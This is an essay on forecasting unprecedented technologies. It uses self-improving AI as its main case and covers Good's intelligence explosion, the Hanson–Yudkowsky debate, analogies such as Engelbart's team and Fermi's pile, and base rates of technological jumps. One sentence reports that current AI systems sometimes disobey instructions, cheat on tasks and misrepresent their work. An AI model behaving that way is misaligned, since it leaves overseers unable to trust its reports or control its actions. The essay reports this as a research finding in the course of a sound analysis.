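# Forecasting Technologies Without Precedent: Analogy, Causal Models and Abstraction

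## What it means to forecast a technology without precedent

Technological forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive and what it will change. Most of it relies on historical records. An analyst predicting the price of solar panels five years from now plots the past thirty years of prices, and a carmaker predicting how quickly households will adopt electric cars may look at how quickly they adopted earlier new products. This works only if the records cover something similar to the new technology. When nothing quite like it has existed, forecasters reason from past inventions that resemble it in some respect, model the causes at work and project their effects, or look for a description abstract enough to cover both the new technology and some older ones.

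In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the merits of these methods on the blog they then shared. Their case was self-improving AI, meaning AI that does a substantial part of the research that makes the next AI more capable. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it as a thought experiment, but by late 2026 AI companies were partly working this way.

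### Good's argument and the present state of AI research

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Most writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

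Good defines his machine as better than anyone at every intellectual activity, so it must also be better at designing machines. It is less certain that better machines would lead to an explosion. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could keep improving forever without the total gain ever reaching twice the first improvement. Good's passage doesn't give a rate of improvement, and most of the later argument about self-improving AI is about that rate.

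No AI system yet builds its own successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so in an essay on 30 November 2026, but added that this might change in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes and attacks the essay. AI systems do already carry out a large part of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The 26% should be read with some care. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and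 had its own model, Claude, judge how far Claude did each kind of work. On that scale, AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and ran none of it with full autonomy. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

How much faster AI progress has become as a result is harder to determine. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but judged that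 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports may well be too high, but the gap between twelve and two is also consistent with faster researchers still having to wait for experiments to finish.

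On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. So even the claim that self-improvement has reached a given level is partly a forecast.

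### Three senses of "without precedent"

People who call self-improving AI unprecedented can mean at least three different things.

Calling a technology unprecedented may mean that nobody has observed a member of its class. Whether that is true depends on how widely the forecaster draws the reference class, which is the set of past cases to which a new case is assigned. A town that has never held a marathon has no record of its own to consult when deciding which roads to close, but it can ask towns of similar size that have held one. Similarly, nobody has observed an AI running the whole of AI research, but there are past cases of technologies that help to make their own successors. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that engineers have long used better computer chips to run the tools that design the next chips. The central question in the dispute over abstractions is whether a class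 that wide is still informative about AI.

Or they may mean that the technology combines familiar parts in a new way. Even if nobody has ever carried a particular wardrobe up a particular staircase, a tape measure can settle whether it will go round the bend. No record of earlier attempts is needed, because only the widths of the wardrobe and the stairwell matter, and neither will change before the move. Self-improving AI also has familiar parts, including data centres, training methods and programs that write code. The arrangement is new because the AI that the research produces is then used to do more research. It is less clear that anyone can measure these parts as well as they can measure a wardrobe.

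The most troublesome meaning of "without precedent" is that the causes behind the past data have changed. If a commuter has five years of journey times, all close to half an hour, and the council then closes a bridge on the route, the record is no longer a good basis for predicting tomorrow's journey, because those times depended on the bridge. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, made the same point about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He accepted extending that curve from 2008 to 2015 but objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because every point on it came from human engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he thought progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much or whether the curve would stay exponential.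 He also observed that a trend can break without a huge change in its causes, as when house prices rose for a long time and then fell.

These meanings call for different remedies. Each new marathon adds a member to a class that was empty, but five more years of data from before the bridge closed would not help the commuter. If METR's attribution is right, AI research is already in a position much like the commuter's, because the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 came from work that people mostly did themselves and understates what has happened since.

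### Yudkowsky's three kinds of problem

Psychologists who study planning distinguish two ways of making a prediction. The inside view uses the details of the case at hand, such as its parts, plan and likely obstacles. The outside view ignores these details and uses the outcomes of a reference class of similar cases. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives an example that shows why the outside view is well regarded. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar tasks in the past, they said one day before the deadline, so their past experience would have given a better forecast than their plans did.

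Yudkowsky accepted results like this and asked how far they reach. His answer sorts problems by what the forecaster knows about their causes.

He recommends what he calls the strong inside view when every part of a problem is precisely predictable. For example, engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch, or check a chip's design before manufacture, and get a definite answer about something that has never happened.

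He recommends the outside view when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble. The student should assume that this essay will go like the earlier ones and resist adjusting for reasons this time will be different.

He thinks the outside view also fails for new things when the context has changed greatly and the underlying causes have a different structure. People who try it end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. He would then use the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only on questions where the support heavily favors one answer. This allows a conclusion such as "things should speed up here", but not a claim that the doubling time of some exponential should fall by half. He thinks this limit may be permanent. He doubts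 that even perfect reasoning would reveal how long an AI will take to solve a given problem before it has solved it, since the answer may depend on solutions that nobody has yet explored.

Something is new in Yudkowsky's sense when its causes have changed and nobody can calculate the effect. An empty reference class is not enough, since the first moon flight had no predecessor but was still a calculable problem. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether a difference from past cases amounts to a structural change, and a student attached to a plan can always find a reason why this essay differs from the others. Yudkowsky said that he had to some extent produced the argument for his scheme after the conclusion, because he had been making only qualitative predictions for years before he explained why. He also could not think of a historical case in which the weak inside view and trend extrapolation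 gave conflicting predictions, which would have let him compare their records.

### Analogy, causal model and abstraction

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, predicted Socrates' death from hemlock in two ways. The first prediction was that Socrates would die because he is human and other humans have died after drinking hemlock. The second started from his biochemistry. Hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, and Socrates has such junctions, so the poison will disrupt his. A forecaster could make the second prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock, provided they had seen how many other organic molecules behave.

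The prediction from other people's deaths is an analogy, an inference that a new case (the target) will share a further feature with known cases (the source) because they are alike in other respects. It requires some earlier deaths but no chemistry. The prediction from coniine uses a causal model, a description of which quantities influence which others, and how, from which we can work out what follows if one of them changes. With enough chemistry, we can use such a model without any record of earlier deaths. We can also use it to predict things that we couldn't learn from a list of deaths, such as what a drug that protected the junction would do. But the model is only as good as the chemistry behind it, and in Athens in 399 BC everyone knew what hemlock did but nobody knew the chemistry.

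One reader commented under the post that the comparison was unfair because it gave one prediction to a five-year-old and the other to a college graduate. The reader also asked a more useful question, which was how much you think you know about the underlying mechanics of the thing you are analysing. We now know a great deal about how hemlock works, but Yudkowsky himself claimed to know only enough about self-improving AI to draw qualitative conclusions.

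Hanson did not accept that a forecaster must choose between analogy and causal modelling. In a comment that opens *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he said they are two of many ways of reasoning with abstractions. An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest, and so decides which things count as alike. The Socrates example supports him at least in that both reasoners must choose what to leave out before they can start. The person who reasons from earlier deaths keeps only "human", while the chemist keeps Socrates' nerves and muscles and drops his age, his trial and his philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that the choice itself needs causal reasoning behind it.

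### What a forecast of effects has to deliver

"What will self-improving AI do?" is too vague a question for any of these methods. The disputes since 2008 have been about four more specific questions, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Speed refers to how fast AI improves once it does much of the research, and whether that pace keeps rising. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. A company that steadily makes two years' progress every year meets neither definition.

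Size is how far the improvement goes before it stops and how much the rest of the world changes. Speed doesn't always determine size. Yudkowsky allowed that computation might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop for good. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that surpasses people generally might not speed up other technologies very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

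Concentration concerns whether the gains end up with one system, company or state. In a post published the same day as Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View*, Hanson called this their largest disagreement. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Counting the systems may also be difficult. Good (1962) remarked that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one or several. He hoped there would eventually be only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

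Timing is when all this begins. According to Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, but that progress so far did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting several months. Agreement about dates settles little else. Hanson and Yudkowsky still differed at least tenfold on the chance of a single, sudden winner.

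## Arguing from similar inventions

Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency argued from analogy when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. They judged the British port of Milford Haven to be the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers who studied the decision pointed out that Milford Haven had not been running long enough to show whether it was safe. In February 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use the case to illustrate their suspicion that people often stop searching once they find one analogy that supports their forecast.

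Milford Haven and the port it was compared to were at least both oil ports. People have compared self-improving AI to things as different as a 1960s software team and the origin of life, and these comparisons suggest very different futures. Choosing among them requires some idea of what makes one analogy better than another.

### The parts of an analogy

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid's argument is one of the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), and it has the same parts as a forecast about AI.

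In Reid's analogy, the Earth is the source and a planet such as Mars is the target. Reid matches features of one with features of the other. Some are known likenesses, such as the orbit around the sun, and others are known differences. Nobody has yet checked the target for the remaining features of the source, such as life. John Maynard Keynes, in a 1921 book on probability, called these groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The prediction is that the target also has one of the features in the neutral group.

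The philosopher of science Mary Hesse wrote such arguments out as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity between the two, such as the Earth having a moon and Mars having moons. Each column shows how the features of a single thing depend on one another, such as whether having a moon helps support life. The similarities Reid lists are real, but moons and rotation are a reason to expect life on Mars only if something connects them with life on Earth.

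Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no fixed way to count properties and the person presenting the analogy can choose which ones to mention, so an advocate will list likenesses and a critic will list differences. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 0.9 probability that they will agree in the next one. Many likenesses are also irrelevant. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of equal length do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for telling valid analogies from invalid ones.

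In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Electricity is not much like water, but the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the wire's resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of water times a constant, so we can use what we know about one to make predictions about the other. In Gentner's theory, the preferred mappings carry over many connected relations, especially relations between relations, such as one change causing another. On this view, a comparison with self-improving AI depends less on shared names, such as "neural networks" for both brains and AI programs, than on whether the earlier technology also helped to improve the process that produced it.

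Matching relations can still mislead, because a shared feature may count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is also freezing. But cold works against life, so the analogy gives a stronger argument for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and probably more favourable to life.

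The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore first asks the advocate to state how, in the source, the shared features are linked to the feature being inferred for the target. A critic can then ask whether any known difference would stop that link from holding in the target. If none would, the analogy passes, however few similarities it contains. In the Antarctic case, anyone who has to explain how temperature affects life will notice that cold counts against the conclusion.

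Hesse had required the link to be causal, which would rule out some good predictions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including the colour of its light and its crooked path. He predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, although he knew of no cause connecting it with the other twelve. Bartha also allows the link to be a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof.

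Franklin ended his list by asking for the experiment to be made. Many analogies are likewise meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, and Bartha defends his conditions only for that purpose. Forecasters usually want a probability, which is much harder to get from an analogy. Even an excellent analogy for a sudden takeover by one AI might show only that we should take the possibility seriously. It would not settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how likely such a takeover is.

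### Engelbart's tools as a source for self-improving AI

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints an exchange in which Hanson and Yudkowsky each do roughly what Bartha asks. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company called UberTool. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Sometimes these relations form a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and each tool aids the next a lot, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while.

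Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering UberTool, a company that has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions on a burst of development in which the tools improve one another. UberTool would keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He pointed out that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

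He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart led a skilled team that built such tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what the most powerful invention of his century could do, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. It had not come close to displacing anyone, and its tools didn't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools.

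Self-improving AI resembles this in that a small group uses its own products to make better products, and has a head start in a technology with very wide uses. Hanson infers from the analogy that the group will not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. His reason is that most tools need thousands of small insights, far more than a few key ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a team working alone will run short of them. He doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. He asks why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable for this reason, it would be reasonable when the small team consists of AIs.

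Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, for a reason that wouldn't apply to AI. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text. But most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the tools didn't help with. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter by a factor of ten, a tool he expected to make people 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. The same applies to the work of inventing better tools. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on itself might make it 50% faster but no better at finding improvements, so running it on itself again would achieve nothing.

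A second weakness was that Engelbart's team depended on the outside world for nearly everything, including its hardware, its electricity and the progress made by thousands of engineers elsewhere. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to that progress. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work done outside. He could accept Hanson's link for tools that people use but reject it for tools that do the thinking themselves.

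Hanson thought this difference was smaller than Yudkowsky claimed. He had already said that he didn't see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human tool teams do. He also asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s equipment. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain would not settle the question, because what matters is whether the gain leads to tools that produce further gains.

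Engelbart's case couldn't settle the disagreement, because his team lacked a large community and its tools didn't help with the hard part of the work. Either would have been enough to explain the team's failure, so we can't tell which was responsible. Yudkowsky's percentages were illustrations, not measurements, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. To separate the explanations, we would need something like a small, isolated team whose tools did the thinking, and no such team existed in 2008.

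By late 2026, AI was doing part of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people, which weakens the analogy at the point where Yudkowsky attacked it. But Anthropic's employees felt far more productive than the pace of its models' improvement would suggest. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's gap between 20% and 2%, where a tool speeds up much of the work but not the part that limits progress. An AI company that buys its chips also shares Engelbart's problem of being unable to improve things it doesn't make.

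### Other sources and what they predict

Engelbart's team is only one possible analogy. The table lists the main alternatives, the outcome each one suggests, and the difference most likely to make the comparison misleading.

| Source | What happened | Suggested outcome for self-improving AI | Difference that threatens the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's team | It built tools for building tools, then lost its funding | No single project pulls far ahead | People still did the thinking |
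| Cities | They improved through many small changes | AI improves gradually | Developers can copy an AI and test changes on the copy |
| Electricity | Factories took decades to get the full benefit | The wider economy changes slowly | AI companies can adopt their own tools quickly |
| Nuclear chain reaction | It took off once it passed a threshold | Progress suddenly accelerates | Each improvement to an AI has to be a new one |
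| First replicator | Its descendants became all the life we know | One lineage ends up with everything | It had no competitors |

Hanson added the example of cities to the debate in 2010. One analysis valued the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002, and most of that value comes from how the city is organised, because people pay to be near other people. Nobody deeply understands why that organisation works. In principle, someone could discover a mathematical theory of cities, use it to build a vastly better city, and fund still better designs with the profits. Hanson thinks we rightly ignore this possibility, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and anyone redesigning all of it at once would have to be very sure which changes were good. He thinks the same is true of minds, because their parts depend on one another in intricate ways.

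The link he states is plausible, but it depends on how serious mistakes are. City planners can't build a second New York to test a different street plan, but AI developers can copy a program, change the copy and test both versions. They don't need to know in advance which changes are good if they can try a lot of them. This gets harder when the only convincing test is to train a large new model, which may take months, and AI development then becomes more like city planning.

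People who expect AI to change the world gradually often compare it to electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do so in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that its effects will arrive over decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they had rearranged their buildings, machines and working practices around electric power, which took decades. The analogy relies on the principle that a general-purpose technology brings large gains only as fast as organisations can reorganise to use it.

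This link looks weak inside an AI company. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in under a year and a half, far faster than factories adopted electric motors. Software companies have little machinery to move, and at an AI company the people adopting the tool are the ones who built it. The analogy looks stronger elsewhere, because better software does not reorganize the premises, staff and regulations of hospitals or building firms. So the history of electricity could be a good guide to how fast AI changes medicine, but not to how fast AI improves AI.

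Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of a sudden change was the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team tested this under a sports field at the University of Chicago, with a pile of graphite and uranium in 57 layers. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the radiation kept climbing, which nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the earlier pulls. *k* had reached 1.0006, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have faded out. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the twenty-eight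 minutes that Fermi kept the pile running, an increase of about 16,000 times.

If each improvement to an AI leads to more improvements, as each split atom can split others, a small change in the AI's research ability could turn slow progress into very fast progress, with little warning in the earlier record. Yudkowsky used the same comparison to explain how Engelbart's case differed, saying that the tool team's *k*, the average number of further improvements each improvement led to, was well below 1.

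He also explained how the two cases differ. Uranium atoms are interchangeable, so the same event can happen over and over at a rate that physicists can calculate. An AI can't make the same improvement to the same piece of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time, and new ones may be harder to find. Yudkowsky therefore didn't expect smooth growth at a predictable rate, though he thought it still made sense to set the details aside and ask what an AI's average *k* might be. The analogy gives a reason to think that a threshold could exist, but not that AI research is near one, since that depends on *k*, which Fermi's team could measure and nobody in 2008 could estimate for AI.

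The most extreme source of analogy is the first replicator, the molecule or set of molecules that started life on Earth by making copies of itself. Until then, Yudkowsky wrote, a thing was common only if it formed easily or lasted a long time, as stars do. Replicators became common by copying themselves. In his example, if the chance of encountering a pattern was one in 10³⁰ and the pattern made ten billion copies of itself, the chance would rise to one in 10²⁰. But he thought the errors in the copies were far more important. Some faulty copies were better at copying, so they became more numerous and made errors of their own, which began a search for better designs that has continued ever since. Nobody who had watched the previous nine billion years could have predicted the results of that search, such as squirrels, by extrapolating from stars.

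The analogy between self-improving AI and the first replicator suggests an enormous change with a single winner, because all known life descends from that replicator. Hanson accepted almost all of this history but disagreed about what it implies. He thought the replicator won everything because little information leaked to its competitors. When information leaks, competitors can copy whoever is ahead and end up more equal, and he thought it leaks much more now than when life began. He pointed to farming and industry, which spread with far less inequality between winners and losers. Yudkowsky himself noted that the first replicator had nobody to share or trade improvements with. An AI company today has rivals who read its papers, hire its staff and use its products.

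Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't compare self-improving AI to anything except the dawn of life, but that he was comparing only the size of the two events and not proposing to extrapolate from one to the other. He was using the analogy to get people to take a possibility seriously. One objection is that people could compare many things that impressed them to the dawn of life, as UberTool's founders no doubt would have.

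Some of these analogies conflict less than they appear to because they are about different questions. The chain reaction concerns how fast AI improves, while electricity concerns how fast everyone else's work changes as a result. Both could be good guides, in which case AI research would advance rapidly while most of the economy took decades to catch up. Engelbart's team and the first replicator do conflict, since they support opposite conclusions about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. Deciding between them requires estimating how much of its progress a leading company produces itself and how quickly its rivals can copy it, and neither analogy provides those figures.

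### An experiment on forecasting with analogies

We can't tell from arguments like these whether people who use analogies make better forecasts. Green and Armstrong tested this with a procedure meant to stop forecasters from settling on the first analogy that suits them. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes. Several experts then each describe as many similar cases as they can think of, without worrying at first about how similar they are. They list the similarities and differences, rate each case for similarity from 0 to 10, and say which listed outcome is closest to what happened in it. The administrator takes the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast, which the expert can't adjust.

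The test used eight real conflicts, disguised where the experts might have recognised them. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand financial support from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. The others included a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid for a telecommunications company. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, so guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time on average.

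Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those using the procedure were right 46% of the time. The procedure did better in seven of the eight conflicts, by varying margins. It raised accuracy from 50% to 92% in the dispute over the dam, but only from zero to 8% in the takeover, where guessing would have scored 25%. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better, by 73% to 57%.

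Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. The most accurate forecasts came from experts who had at least two analogies and who had direct experience of the closest one, either themselves or through someone close to them. These forecasts were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. The 60% figure is the most quoted in the study but also one of the least reliable, because it is based on 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. General expertise did not help, and experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than those with fewer.

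Applying the mechanical rule to the experts' analogies also worked better than letting the experts make the final prediction. After completing the exercise, the experts made their own predictions, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. Although it helped to think of many analogies, accuracy fell to about 40% when Green and Armstrong tried several ways of pooling them all instead of using each expert's closest one.

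Even the results for conflicts should be treated with caution, because the sample was small and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. People who can recall several similar disputes may know more about disputes. If so, asking others to try harder to recall them would help less than the figures suggest. But greater knowledge does not easily explain the difference between the rule's predictions and the experts' own contradictory ones, because the same people supplied both.

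The result is harder to apply to self-improving AI. Pay disputes and takeover bids are common, and many people have lived through several. Green and Armstrong state that their method is useful only where experts can think of analogies. Experts on AI can think of many, but these are remote, such as the origin of life, which nobody has experienced directly. The possible outcomes are also harder to list. A strike either happens or doesn't, but an administrator who tried to list the possible effects of self-improving AI might easily leave out the one that occurred.

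The bigger difficulty is with the similarity ratings, since the forecast comes from the highest-rated case. Suppose the experts were Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson might give Engelbart's team a 7, and the rule would forecast that no single project pulls ahead. Yudkowsky would probably give it a 1, because he thinks the difference between a tool and a mind outweighs everything the two cases share. He would rate only the first replicator highly, and he has said he wouldn't extrapolate from that. The administrator would have one forecast and one refusal, and would learn only that the two disagree about which features are important. With pay disputes, we can check afterwards whether highly rated analogies led to more accurate forecasts than the others. To check that for self-improving AI, we would need several earlier cases of the same kind with known outcomes. In the experiment, experts who were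 asked for analogies but couldn't think of any were right 34% of the time.

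## Base rates from past inventions

Green and Armstrong's method takes its forecast from the one past case that an expert thinks is most similar. With dozens of similar cases, a forecaster can instead calculate the share in which a given outcome occurred. This share is the outcome's base rate, and predicting from base rates is called reference class forecasting.

### How reference class forecasting works

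In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working with a team on a long writing project and asking a colleague, Seymour, to consider similar teams instead of their own. Seymour estimated that 40% of those teams had failed and that finishing took seven to ten years. Though informal, the estimate reflected setbacks that plans leave out. Most of the ways a plan can go wrong are too unlikely for anyone to allow for, but in a big project something probably will go wrong. The earlier teams hadn't foreseen their setbacks either, but their completion times include the resulting delays.

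In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases, so their forecasts rely too much on their plans. Reference class forecasting is meant to correct this. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects and calculates the average and spread of their outcomes. In the simplest version, the class average becomes the forecast for the new project.

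Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, built a database of them to provide base rates for forecasts. According to *The outside view*, planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, so a city should expect far fewer passengers on a new line than its own model predicts. Decision-makers have used the database for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) quotes the American Planning Association recommending the method for "non-routine projects". A first tram line is non-routine for the city that builds it, but it has precedents in other cities.

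To use a base rate, a forecaster needs enough finished cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The new case should also be about as similar to the old ones as they are to one another. Edinburgh's tram meets this condition if the old cases are other cities' trams. Self-improving AI fits less well among past inventions. Those inventions vary widely, but people led the research behind all of them, so AI that runs its own research would differ from each of them in a way that they don't differ from one another. A forecaster can still use past inventions to answer a narrower question, such as how often progress in a technology suddenly jumps.

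### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts spent about five years on that question, hoping to learn whether AI is likely to make such a jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

AI Impacts (2019) found these trends by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers collected around ninety candidates and never finished examining about fifty of them. Because they were looking for jumps, their sample almost certainly contains more jumps than a random one would. They describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

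They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has added 200 units, or a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. This judgement is needed because a noisy or sparse record will often contain a point far from any trend line.

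The group found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first giant Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic and a ceramic superconductor from 1987.

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern, a 19th-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing at a steady exponential rate, the Great Eastern arrived some 400 years early. But Royal Navy ships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing faster and faster. On a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It was a commercial failure, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

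Steady progress on one measure can also produce a jump on another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. When two pilots managed it in 1919, their average speed was around four times that of the fastest liner. A forecaster might have predicted this jump from the speed and range of aircraft, but earlier Atlantic crossings showed only decades of slightly faster ships.

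Nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive power for a given weight, though perhaps none by another measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, far longer than anyone has been making explosives. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

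The same researchers also compared the costs of nuclear and conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, producing one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to around $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because it sets the price of a whole nuclear bomb against that of the bare explosive, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper explosives. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones. That would also fit the survey's finding that jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship.

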